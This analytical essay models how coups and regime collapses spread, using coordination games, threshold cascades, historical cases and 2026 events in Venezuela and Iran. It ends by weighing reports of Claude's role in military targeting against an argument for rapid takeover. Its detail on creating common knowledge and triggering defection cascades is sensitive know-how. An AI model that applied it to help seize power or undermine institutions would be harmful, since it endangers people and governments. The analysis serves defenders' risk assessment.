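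This range applies only once somebody has attempted a coup. The chance of an attempt in a given year is separate, and has historically been very low in these countries. Multiplying the two gives the yearly risk of a successful coup. A defender with evidence that an attack is under way should leave out the yearly chance of an attempt, because the long absence of coups is no longer a reason to expect that nobody will try.

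## Modelling whether officials and soldiers obey, wait or defect

The success rate of past coups doesn't show how the people inside a particular government will behave during one. Most of them will learn that something is happening from a phone call, a rumour or the television. They may then have only a few hours to decide whether to obey, wait or change sides.

Singh's *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by doing what the others do, so soldiers do what they expect other soldiers to do. A review on the political science site Good Authority contrasts this with two older views, that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side wins, as in an election. The reviewer had once argued that Lesotho was unlikely to have another coup because polls showed that its people rejected military rule, and concedes in the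 review that the argument was mistaken.

### A game with two battalions

Suppose a capital has two battalions, A and B, and a group of officers has just announced on the radio that it has taken power. Both commanders would prefer to keep the government, but they care more about not fighting each other and not ending up alone on the losing side. The table gives these preferences as numbers, with A's payoff first in each cell.

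| | B obeys the government | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys the government** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If commander B obeys, commander A gets a payoff of 3 by obeying and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 0 by obeying. B faces the same payoffs, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both obey and one where both defect. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither commander can do better by changing course alone.

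Which of the two happens depends on what the commanders expect. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will defect. Defecting is worth 2*q* to A on average, and obeying is worth 3(1 − *q*), so A defects if *q* is greater than 3/5. Two commanders who both prefer the government will still bring it down if each thinks the other is more than 60 percent likely to defect.

Stronger loyalty makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If keeping the government were worth 9 to each commander instead of 3, A would have to be about 82 percent sure that B would defect before defecting too. The bad equilibrium disappears only if a commander would rather obey even when the other defects.

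Some soldiers do feel that way, and Singh's critics think the theory neglects them. Orbach points out that in Germany in 1944 both the plotters and their enemies assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. Sutton objects that the theory assumes soldiers care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and politics. Singh's best evidence for that assumption comes from Ghana, where most of the officers interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. These officers had fought on both sides, which makes their answer more believable, but an opportunist would also say he had wanted to protect his men.

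The table leaves out the option of waiting, which many officers will prefer for as long as they can. Waiting helps whichever side can win without them. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of Singh's book and two others, describes how Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. Most other soldiers had heard only rumours, and standing aside was safer than risking being the only unit to fight the new government, which was all Rawlings needed from them. Plotters who need other units to help hold a city are in a much weaker position, because they can't use the units that wait. An assessor should therefore work out which side wins if most of the army does nothing.

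### Making a fact

Singh describes successful coup plotters as "making a fact". They convince the army that the coup has already succeeded, and because officers want to be on the winning side, their support makes the claim true.

Each officer needs to believe that the coup will succeed and to know that other officers believe it too. Suppose a plotter phones twenty colonels one at a time and persuades each of them that it will succeed. Each colonel still has to wonder whether the other nineteen got a call and believed it. The colonels lack common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. A national broadcast can create it in a minute, because everyone who hears it knows that the others are hearing it too.

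In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh uses this reasoning to explain why social media is a poor substitute for broadcasting. The Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó had just called on the army to change sides. An officer who saw Guaidó's post could not tell how many other officers had seen it, and would expect few had, since following Guaidó's account could draw the attention of military intelligence. Even a viral post spreads far more slowly than a broadcast, and Singh notes that "coups happen in hours". Guaidó also appeared with low-ranking soldiers in the background, but a senior officer at his side would have been more convincing.

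A broadcast claim of victory can work even if nobody believes it. An officer who doesn't believe it should still go along with it if the other officers seem likely to believe it, or to think that everyone else will. That gives plotters a reason to announce success early. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh warns journalists that when plotters claim to be in control, "it's usually premature".

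Meetings can create common knowledge too. In 1978 almost all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove President Acheampong, but they needed an excuse to all meet without him. Acheampong then sent a general a letter criticising the command structure, and the general used it to call a series of meetings. The officers' opinions hardly changed, but each learned what the others thought, and the meetings ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office.

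A government sometimes helps its opponents by showing fear in public. Before Rawlings's coup, the Ghanaian authorities broadcast warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate. Any soldier listening could conclude that the government was frightened and that the rest of the army now knew it.

### Thresholds and cascades

An army has many units, and they don't all decide at once. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) sets out the standard model for this. A person's threshold is the share of the group that has to join in before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero acts even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 80 percent waits until the outcome is nearly settled.

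Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one rioter, because nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

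Soldiers and officials can defect in a defection cascade, where each defection makes the next more likely. The cascade stops when too few people have defected to meet anyone else's threshold for joining them.

Granovetter expresses the process in one line:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has joined by round *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less. If 60 percent have joined by the second round, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will have joined by the third. The cascade stops when a round adds nobody. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states that for the cascade to reach everyone in a group of *N* people, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* people or fewer, for every whole number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1.

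A small change in thresholds can decide whether a riot spreads even without the artificial spacing of the first example. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and any threshold below zero counts as zero. With a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12.2, the formula gives a riot of about six people, but at 12.3 everyone joins. An opinion survey of the group would find no difference between the two cases.

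### Hidden preferences and East Germany

Under a repressive government, people also hide what they want. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. A person who dislikes the government supports it in public because open opposition is dangerous, and everyone else, seeing only the public support, concludes that opposition is hopeless. *Power Lies Trembling* quotes Kuran's figures for a similar mistake in the United States in the 1970s, when 18 percent of white Americans favoured segregation but 47 percent believed that most white people did.

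When officials hide their opinions, their thresholds for joining a protest can fall for years with no visible effect. As they grow disillusioned, each would join a smaller protest than before, but none acts because nobody else has. A minor event can then set off a cascade far larger than it seems to justify.

East Germany is one of the best-known examples. In May 1989 the authorities announced that almost 99 percent of voters had backed the official candidates in local elections. The count was fraudulent, but few people were openly challenging the government. That autumn, protesters began marching through Leipzig on Monday evenings. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched, and the security forces, who had assembled in large numbers, let them pass. More than 100,000 came the following Monday. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned on October 18, and the Berlin Wall opened on November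 9.

Kuran's account explains why the revolution surprised the government, foreign observers and the protesters themselves. None of them could have counted the government's opponents in advance, because the opponents hid their views from one another as well as from the police. Once the government had fallen, people spoke openly about their opposition to it, and the revolution began to look inevitable. Some of them were probably exaggerating, since supporters of a fallen regime have good reason to claim they never liked it. Interviews conducted afterwards may therefore overstate how much opposition was hidden.

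### What sets the speed

The time a cascade takes is roughly the number of rounds it needs, multiplied by the length of a round:

time to collapse ≈ rounds × time per round

A round is the time a person takes to find out what others have done, decide, and visibly act. The number of rounds depends on how the thresholds are distributed. The table shows the results of Granovetter's formula for four groups of 100 people, each with two possible round lengths.

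| Thresholds in the group | Rounds until everyone has joined | With 10-minute rounds | With 6-hour rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 0, the other 99 at 1 | 2 | 20 minutes | 12 hours |
| Bell curve, average 25, standard deviation 20 | 5 | 50 minutes | 30 hours |
| Bell curve, average 25, standard deviation 12.3 | 36 | 6 hours | 9 days |
| One person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | 100 | About 17 hours | 25 days |

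The third group should worry a defender most. After 30 rounds, only about 11 of its 100 members have joined and the cascade seems to have stalled, but six rounds later all 100 have joined. A slow start is therefore weak evidence that an institution is holding.

In Leipzig a round lasted a week, because people could see the size of the crowd only on Mondays. A broadcast shortens each round because everyone learns the news at the same time. It can also reduce the number of rounds by persuading people with very different thresholds that most of the army has already switched sides. Machines that all run the same software could switch sides in a single round.

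A forecast of collapse within hours therefore depends on there being few rounds, each lasting minutes. Better communications shorten the rounds, but they also let loyal units find one another sooner.

### Two models from 2026

Granovetter's model treats everyone as equally important, which is wrong for a coup. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza models a coup as a coordination problem among members of the elite, whose influence comes from their arms, their command and how close they are to the centre of power. Adding people without these advantages contributes nothing. An assessor who accepts this should consider which positions defectors hold rather than how many defectors there are, because the defection of the officer commanding the palace guard may matter more than that of a brigade on the border.

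Capozza also argues that because the winners of a coup purge the losers, officers who might have waited for others to take the risk try to move first. This would shorten a cascade. A reputation for brutality helps plotters for the same reason, but only up to a point, because officers don't want to join a junta that might purge its own supporters. Selective terror protects a government under threat, but indiscriminate terror endangers it, perhaps because officers who expect a purge whatever they do have little to lose by joining a plot.

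*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) addresses a different problem. The battalion table has two equilibria, and the theory can't predict which one will occur. The paper uses a global game, which is a coordination game in which each player has slightly different private information.

In the model, a regime's strength *θ* is the share of potential participants who must join a coup to bring it down. If *θ* is zero or less, the regime falls whatever anyone does, and if it is above 1, nobody can overthrow it. People who join a successful coup gain *b*, people who join a failed one lose *k*, and people who stay out neither gain nor lose. Each person sees only a private signal of *θ*, which contains some random error, and joins if the regime looks weak enough.

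When the errors are very small, the model has only one outcome. The regime falls if

*θ* ≤ *b* ÷ (*b* + *k*)

A person who is exactly undecided about joining can't tell whether other people's signals are higher or lower than their own, and so has to treat every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches *θ* is then 1 − *θ*. Joining is worth (1 − *θ*)*b* − *θk*, which is zero when *θ* equals *b* ÷ (*b* + *k*). If participants stand to gain as much as they could lose, they can overthrow any regime that half of them could bring down. If the gain is three times the loss, they can overthrow even one that takes three-quarters of them to bring down.

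In the model, rewards and punishments affect the outcome even though everyone is only trying to guess what others will do. This holds only if private information is precise enough. When people rely mostly on information they all share, the model can again have more than one outcome. That fits Singh's emphasis on broadcasts, which replace many private impressions with one public claim.

Baker and colleagues fitted the model to the Cline Center's data, using the recorded type of each coup as a rough measure of how many people took part. They classified 82 cases as strong because the coup had popular support, and 71 of these (87 percent) succeeded, as did 55 percent of the 559 intermediate cases. None of the 198 weak cases succeeded, but these were coded as conspiracies rather than attempts, so the zero probably results from how the category was defined. Popular support is also an imperfect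 measure of how many soldiers joined, and historians may be more likely to notice it when a coup succeeded.

They also simulated what would have happened if potential participants had received more reliable information. The number of successful coups hardly changed from the actual 173. The number of strong coups that failed fell from three to about one, because fewer people joined a losing side by mistake, but three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

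A more basic doubt is whether global games describe how people behave. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given these models only limited support, and that simpler models, in which people reason just a few steps ahead, often describe behaviour better. Frightened, tired officers are unlikely to reason more carefully than students in a laboratory.

### Moscow, Turkey and Syria

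If the coordination theory is right, beliefs about who is winning should shift before most units move, and units should be able to cascade toward either side. Three cases offer a rough test.

| | Soviet Union, August 1991 | Turkey, July 2016 | Syria, November–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | August 19, early morning: the plotters announce emergency rule and tanks enter Moscow | July 15, about 10 p.m.: jets fly over Ankara and tanks block Istanbul's bridges | November 27: rebels attack in Aleppo province |
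| First big public signal | August 19, around midday: Boris Yeltsin denounces the coup from on top of a tank | Just after midnight: President Erdoğan appears on television by video call | November 30: rebels hold most of Aleppo |
| Turning point | Night of August 20–21: the planned attack on the parliament does not happen | Early hours of July 16: crowds and trucks block troops | December 5: the army loses Hama |
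| End | August 21: the coup collapses | Morning of July 16: soldiers surrender | December 8: Assad flees and Damascus falls |
| Length | About three days | Less than half a day | 11 days |

The Soviet plotters included most of the senior members of the government and had far more force in Moscow than Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. But they failed to arrest Yeltsin, who reached the Russian parliament and made speeches there. His allies spread rumours that the coup was falling apart and, according to Orbach, that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters argued among themselves and delayed. Yeltsin's side had in effect created an expectation that the coup would fail, partly by spreading false information.

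Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin's *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* compares the 1991 Soviet coup attempt with the removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Soviet citizens learned of the 1964 coup only after it was over and the new leaders had replaced the palace guards, so no one had a chance to rally to Khrushchev. In 1991 a partly free press allowed protests to begin the same evening.

The Soviet case fits Singh's theory well, though Singh chose the case. It is also consistent with the older view of a coup as a battle, because if the plotters had captured Yeltsin in the first hour, hesitant officers might have had nobody to rally around.

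Turkey is a harder test because Singh's book came out before the coup attempt. As the theory seems to recommend, the plotters seized the state broadcaster and put out a statement in the name of a "Peace at Home Council". But they named no leader, and Esen and Gumuscu (2017) report in *Turkey* that most of them were brigadier generals and colonels. They held the chief of the general staff captive, but he refused to support them, so they lacked the advantage that top commanders bring to a coup.

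The prime minister was on live television within about an hour, calling the operation an insurrection. Erdoğan followed on CNN Turk, whose owner the ruling party had often targeted. The broadcast therefore reached people who disliked the president and showed them that a critic of the government was not siding with the coup. Officials told imams at more than 86,000 mosques to recite a funeral prayer over their loudspeakers as an act of defiance. The opposition parties also condemned the coup.

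The ruling party was even faster at the local level. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, party officials met within fifteen minutes of the first news and had contacted 105,000 members within half an hour. Thousands of people then blocked the gate of the local army base, and its tanks never got out. In Istanbul, local authorities used 6,000 trucks and earthmovers as barricades.

A survey taken in Istanbul eleven days later provides rare data on people with low thresholds. Of those who had gone into the streets before Erdoğan asked them to, 57 percent were members of the ruling party. The cascade began mostly among people who already belonged to an organisation and could expect their neighbours to turn out with them.

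It is harder to show that the crowds changed officers' minds. Esen and Gumuscu write only that the crowds possibly kept many cautious officers from joining. Soldiers may have avoided fighting one another, since only 5 soldiers died on the government's side, compared with 173 civilians and 62 police officers. The government later arrested 151 of the country's 358 generals and admirals, but this is weak evidence of a deeply divided army because people arrested in a purge may not have taken part in the coup attempt.

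Orbach concludes from the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey that Singh overrates the single broadcast and underrates civilians. RUSI's *A Coup to End Coups in Turkey?* blames the failure on the plotters' lack of a communications strategy. These judgements are compatible with the coordination theory. One television station could create common knowledge in Ghana in the 1970s, but in Turkey every officer could see that the president was alive, free and on another channel. The crowds are evidence against Singh's claim that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. They also limit Capozza's claim about numbers, because enough unarmed people at the gate of a base can stop a seizure of power, even if they may add nothing to one.

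Cascades turned against the challenger in earlier attempts too. In Tokyo in February 1936, Orbach writes, sympathetic generals were better placed than their opponents for the first few hours, and some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rebels and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. Once the order was known, no important officer could support the rebels, and their own soldiers deserted them. Boleslavsky and colleagues list coups that popular protest helped to reverse, including France in 1961 and Venezuela in 2002.

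Syria's army collapsed in a complete cascade. The attackers were rebels who already held territory in the north-west, not coup plotters, but the army still had to decide whether to obey. The front lines had barely moved for more than four years when the offensive began. Aleppo, one of the country's two largest cities, fell in about three days. Government troops fought for Hama for several days but largely abandoned Homs, which fell on the night of December 7. By then, fighters in the south, far from the original offensive, had risen up and taken Daraa. President Bashar al-Assad had ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers on December 4. The raise might have bought some loyalty a year earlier, but it gave soldiers no reason to think the army would win.

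An alternative explanation is that Syria's army was weak. Its soldiers were poorly paid, and Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah could not rescue it as they had before. This weakness helps to explain why thresholds were low, but it does less to explain the timing of the collapse, because the army had been weak for years. Resistance faded from one city to the next, which looks more like a cascade, as when Afghan garrisons surrendered one after another in 2021. Without records of what individual commanders knew and when, nobody can separate the two explanations cleanly.

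### Estimating thresholds in advance

The most serious objection to threshold models is that nobody can observe a threshold until the person acts, so the theory can explain any outcome after the event. A modeller can attribute an army's collapse to low thresholds or its survival to a gap in them. *Power Lies Trembling* praises Singh's model but admits that Singh makes few predictions in advance.

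People's motives can remain unclear even in hindsight. An eyewitness who spent many hours in the crowds of 1989 in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague writes in The New York Review of Books that historians have since learned a good deal about what the leaders did, but little new about what moved ordinary people to come out. Granovetter also warns that it is risky to infer what individuals wanted from what the group did.

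Granovetter assumed that people act at exactly their threshold, so a single missing threshold can stop a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko partly address this problem by letting simulated people occasionally join a little early or late, or drop out again, by mistake. The average error rate was about 3 percent in one version. These mistakes made the crowd more predictable, because when a single threshold is missing, someone usually joins by mistake and the cascade continues. The result then depends less on one person and more on how strongly the group as a whole wants to act, which an assessor might be able to estimate.

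The same randomness can start a cascade in a group with nobody willing to go first, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. An institution with hundreds of thousands of members probably contains someone who will act rashly, so a defender shouldn't rely on the absence of an obvious ringleader. The simulated people are very simple, however, and the model leaves out the possibility that soldiers who act too early may be shot, which would discourage others.

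An assessor who doesn't know anyone's threshold can still use the model, for example by trying several plausible distributions of thresholds and counting how many end in collapse. If small changes reverse the result, as changing the standard deviation from 12.2 to 12.3 did, the forecast should be that either outcome is possible.

The length of a round is easier to estimate, because it depends on things people can observe before any attack. An exercise can show how long a garrison takes to learn what the neighbouring garrison has done, check whether an order is genuine, and get its vehicles out of the gate. If a round takes three hours, a collapse that needs five rounds will take 15 hours, and anyone who claims it could happen in one hour has to explain how the attacker would shorten or skip rounds.

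## Judging what the loss of the leader does

Removing the person at the top is the most obvious way to start a defection cascade. The whole institution hears the news within hours, and for a while its members may not know whose orders count. To estimate how much this matters, an assessor has to compare two probabilities:

effect of the loss = chance of collapse without the leader − chance of collapse with the leader still in place

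Attackers usually strike governments that are already at war or facing a revolt, and some of those governments would have fallen even if they had kept their leaders. Afghanistan's army, for example, had mostly dissolved before Ashraf Ghani fled.

### Hits and near misses

In November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb went off there. The timing was luck and had nothing to do with the state of Germany. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from peaceful countries in many ways, so researchers can learn more by using this kind of luck to compare attempts that succeed with attempts that narrowly fail. The countries in those two groups may differ very little beforehand, so if they then develop differently, the leader's death is the most likely reason.

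In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken applied this comparison to assassination attempts against world leaders from 1875 to 2004. They found 298 attempts, 59 of which killed the leader. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, and the change tended to last. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Assassinations also changed the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

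This is about as close to an experiment as research on the subject can get. It suggests that leaders matter, at least in autocracies, but that an autocrat's death changes a country's direction in only about one case in eight, on balance. A move towards democracy also isn't a collapse, since a lawful successor can hold an election while soldiers keep obeying orders. Because the study follows countries over years, it can't show what their officials did in the first few hours.

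The method also has a weakness, because it compares successful assassinations with failed ones, and a failed attempt can itself change a regime's chance of falling. Suppose that chance is 20 percent if nobody attacks the leader, 30 percent if an assassin succeeds, and 10 percent if an assassin fails, because the ruler uses the scare to arrest opponents. The gap between success and failure is 20 percentage points, but the leader's death added only 10 compared with no attack.

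### The dispute over armed groups

Governments and armies have removed far more rebel and terrorist leaders than heads of state, so most of the statistics are about armed groups. Researchers who study these groups disagree about what losing a leader does to them.

A 2009 study by the political scientist Jenna Jordan covered 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which leaders of 96 organisations were killed or arrested. Jordan counted a removal as successful if the group was then inactive for two years, and only 17 percent met that test, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. The Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) breaks the result down by size and age. Removing a leader worked 54 percent of the time against groups with fewer than 25 members, but only 9 percent of the time against those with more than 10,000. Nearly a third of groups less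 than ten years old dissolved after losing their leader, while no group that had lasted 40 years or more did.

The 17 percent figure is a share of the 298 incidents, not of the 96 groups. A group that survives five removals and dissolves after the sixth adds five failures and one success. Seventeen percent of 298 is about 51, so if each success ended a different group, roughly half of the groups eventually became inactive after losing a leader. Jordan also argues against the tactic by noting that 70 percent of the groups that never lost a leader this way collapsed too. But governments may put the most effort into removing the leaders of the toughest groups, which would have lasted longer anyway.

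Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, dealt with that problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, as Jones and Olken had. The study covers 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003, which included 118 attempts to kill or capture a top leader. Of these, 46 succeeded. Some attempts fail narrowly. During the US expedition into Mexico in 1916, infiltrators poisoned the coffee of the rebel leader Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it but became only slightly ill.

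Johnston also found that the hits and misses had happened in similar circumstances, based on measures such as national income, army size and the distance of the fighting from the capital. Of the six measures compared, only population differed noticeably, and there was roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would differ that much by luck.

In years when an attempt succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since a campaign in the study had about a 9 percent chance of ending in an average year. Johnston's summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, gives the second figure as "almost 33 percent more likely", which can be misread as a relative increase. If a government had a 10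 percent chance of winning, a 33 percent increase would raise that to about 13 percent, but a 32-point increase would raise it to 42 percent.

Bryan Price, a US Army officer, studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008 and 204 removals of their leaders. Price used a method from medicine, treating the groups as patients and the loss of a leader as the treatment. The Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups* reports that a group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect was half as large by the time a group was ten years old and may have disappeared after about twenty years.

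| | Jordan's 2009 study | Johnston | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 96 groups, 298 removals, 1945–2004 | 90 campaigns, 118 attempts, 46 removals, 1975–2003 | 207 groups, 204 removals, 1970–2008 |
| Comparison | Groups that never lost a leader this way | Attempts that failed | Groups that never lost a leader this way |
| Outcome | Group inactive for two years | Campaign ends, or government wins, that year | Group ends |
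| Main result | 17 percent of removals succeeded | 27 points more likely to end, 32 points more likely to be won | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counted as success. Jordan looked for a quick collapse, while Price also considered groups that ended much later. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, pointed out that only about 30 percent of Price's decapitated groups ended within two years, and that if a group takes ten years to decline, something other than the loss of its leader may be responsible. Jordan also objected that Johnston's comparison of successful and failed strikes leaves out the groups that nobody attacked. A failed strike that kills civilians could strengthen a group, which would make the successful strikes look more effective than they were.

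Some of the contradictions are harder to explain. Jordan found religious groups the hardest to break, with fewer than 5 percent falling apart, but Price found them almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. Price found that size made no difference. Johnston found signs of a larger effect in campaigns more than ten years old, whereas Jordan and Price both found that leaders matter less as a group ages. As Jordan noted, Johnston's older category combined groups aged eleven with groups aged forty, so it might have missed a decline that starts at twenty.

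Johnston's design is the best of the three for testing whether leaders matter, and its results leave little doubt that they do. Jordan's strict test is better suited to judging whether an organisation will collapse quickly. None of the three supports the idea that a large, old organisation normally falls apart within days.

### From armed groups to governments

Price believes that terrorist groups are unusually dependent on their leaders because they are violent, secret and held together by values rather than pay. A charismatic founder is hard to replace, and a group in hiding has good reason not to write down how it works. A government, by contrast, publishes its line of succession, keeps files and pays salaries. Price adds that removing leaders has largely failed against state regimes, though the study's data include no states.

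In a later book that draws on 1,276 cases between 1970 and 2016, reviewed in Miller (2023), *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan similarly argues that armed groups survive mainly because of bureaucracy and local support. Hamas had both, and its leadership survived 81 attacks. The Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a Sri Lankan communist group, relied heavily on the charisma and skill of its leader, Rohana Wijeweera. According to Johnston, after the authorities captured Wijeweera, the remaining commanders failed to carry out the operations he had planned, and the government quickly won.

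Even a single case can support both views. Johnston writes that the capture of Abimael Guzmán in 1992 crippled Peru's Shining Path. Jordan thinks the group declined mainly because it was weakly organised and had lost local support. Both could be right, since a badly organised group would be hurt most by losing its leader.

Most governments employ far more than 10,000 people, and many are over 40 years old. Jordan's results would therefore suggest a chance of collapse below 10 percent in the two years after losing a leader, and lower still in the first week. This is only a rough guide, because a rebel group that has reached 10,000 members has usually shown that it can survive, while a government may have inherited its size along with the state, or have forces that are large mainly on paper, as the Afghan army was.

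### Venezuela, January 2026

Early on January 3, 2026, US forces flew into Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them out of the country. The helicopters departed over the sea about two and a half hours after they arrived at Maduro's compound. Some of Maduro's guards fought, and Cuba reported that 32 of its personnel had died.

The vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The supreme court ordered her to assume the president's powers on January 3. The defence minister announced on January 4 that the armed forces recognised her as acting president, and she took the oath before the National Assembly on January 5. Some accounts date the oath to January 3, the day President Donald Trump told reporters that she had already been sworn in. For estimating the speed of a collapse, the court order matters more than the oath, because it established less than a day after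 the raid whose orders officials should follow.

Most of the government below Maduro stayed in place. The ministers for the army and the police initially kept their jobs, and Rodríguez's brother still ran the National Assembly. The opposition did not take power, and no large part of the army changed sides. If collapse is defined as a loss of obedience, Venezuela's government did not collapse.

The Venezuelan government's policies changed a good deal, however. Trump warned that Rodríguez could fare worse than Maduro if she didn't do what the United States wanted. In the following weeks her government began releasing political prisoners, opened the oil industry further to private companies and accepted American control over oil sales.

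It moved more slowly on elections. *Elecciones en Venezuela* (CNN Chile, 2026) reports that Rodríguez, facing opposition demands and a roadmap pushed by Washington, promised a vote "with the world as witness" but gave no exact date. *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date* (Martinez, 2026) reports that on October 29 she promised that a renewed electoral authority would run it, again without giving a date. She was still acting president in mid-November, when *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (Mann, 2026) described an interview in which she claimed never to have wanted to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked about running. By then she had been in office for more than 300 days, although Venezuela's constitution lets a vice president stand in for an absent president for only 90 days, renewable once.

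### Iran, February 2026

The attack on Iran went much further. On February 28, 2026, US and Israeli strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, and several of the country's most senior commanders. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reports that the strikes also injured Khamenei's son Mojtaba and killed Mojtaba's wife and a son.

Iran fired missiles at Israel and at US bases in the region within hours, so someone could still give orders or had given them beforehand. Under the constitution, the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric take over the supreme leader's duties until the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, chooses a successor. This interim council served for about a week before the Assembly chose Mojtaba Khamenei.

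Iran had prepared for this. Before the war, Ali Khamenei had told senior officials to name several replacements for each important post, as many as four according to press reports. This gave Iran unusual succession depth, meaning the number of named replacements ready for a post. Years earlier, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime, had reorganised itself into 31 provincial commands that could each fight if cut off from Tehran. Their commanders had pre-delegation, meaning standing instructions that gave them authority in advance to act if they lost contact with their superiors.

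With these arrangements, officers had to guess less about one another. An officer who already knows the names of the next two commanders and has orders for when the phones stop working has less reason to wait to see what others do. It is hard to say how much this helped keep soldiers obedient. The foreign attack may have been enough, because changing sides would have meant joining the people bombing them.

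Pre-delegation let Iranian units keep fighting without Tehran, but it may also have made it harder for Tehran to control whom they fought. In the first days of the war, Iranian weapons hit targets in Gulf states, including Oman, which had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. Many people suspected that some units had acted without higher approval. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, encouraged the suspicion by saying that the government had not chosen to attack Oman and that units were following general instructions they had received in advance. He may have been telling the truth, but a government that has embarrassed itself by attacking a friendly neighbour has an obvious motive to blame a local commander.

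Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had still not appeared in public by early December. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that in July he missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and didn't send a written message. *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), also from July, describes a group of military, religious and civilian figures making decisions together, with his own power unclear.

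By August he, or someone acting in his name, seemed to be taking more control. He appointed new military leaders that month, which strengthened a new group of hardliners, according to Sleiman (2026) in *The Militant Republic of Iran*. He also chose Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, to run the national security council. Azizi writes that the supreme leader communicates only in writing or through deputies, and that Rezaei in effect represents him on matters of war and peace.

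On November 30 Rezaei told CNN that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States accepted seven conditions, including lifting its naval blockade of Iranian ports. Nine months after the strike, Iran was poorer and militarily much weaker, but it still had a government that could make demands and keep a major shipping route closed.

The state has survived, but the way it governs may be more worrying than that suggests. Officials have spent most of a year obeying written messages from a man the public never sees. This shows how little a state needs its leader to be visible, but it also means anyone who controlled the channel for those messages could try to issue orders in his name.

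### What AI did in the two operations

Press reports in early 2026 linked both operations to Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. According to the reports, the US military used Claude in the Venezuelan operation through a partnership with the software company Palantir. They did not establish what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising documents to helping plan the raid.

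The Pentagon's Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence so that military staff can find and rank targets. Claude was part of Maven during the US strikes on Iran, and according to press reports the system helped suggest and prioritize targets. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

That pace is impressive, but we can't tell from the figure how many of the targets came from AI, or how many the same staff would have found without it. Many were probably already on lists that the United States and Israel had been building for years. No one has publicly established that Claude or Maven played any part in killing Khamenei, either. The Al Habtoor Research Centre therefore goes beyond the public evidence when it describes both operations as reliant on AI.

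Even if AI did everything its most enthusiastic supporters believe it did, it helped only with finding and hitting key nodes, the first two steps of the argument for rapid takeover. People flew the helicopters, and the attackers in both cases were armed forces with hundreds of aircraft. The record is much less favourable to the attacker on the last step, the transfer of obedience. Iranian soldiers did not start taking orders from Washington or Jerusalem, and Venezuelan soldiers took orders from Maduro's vice president.

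### Reasons to doubt the two cases

Both governments survived, but survival can hide a lot of damage. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, argues that the Iranian regime's survival does not settle whether it came out of the war stronger or more legitimate. This is a good objection to the claim that the strike did Iran no harm. It is a weaker objection to an estimate of how fast institutions collapse, because an army that is badly damaged but still follows orders has not collapsed.

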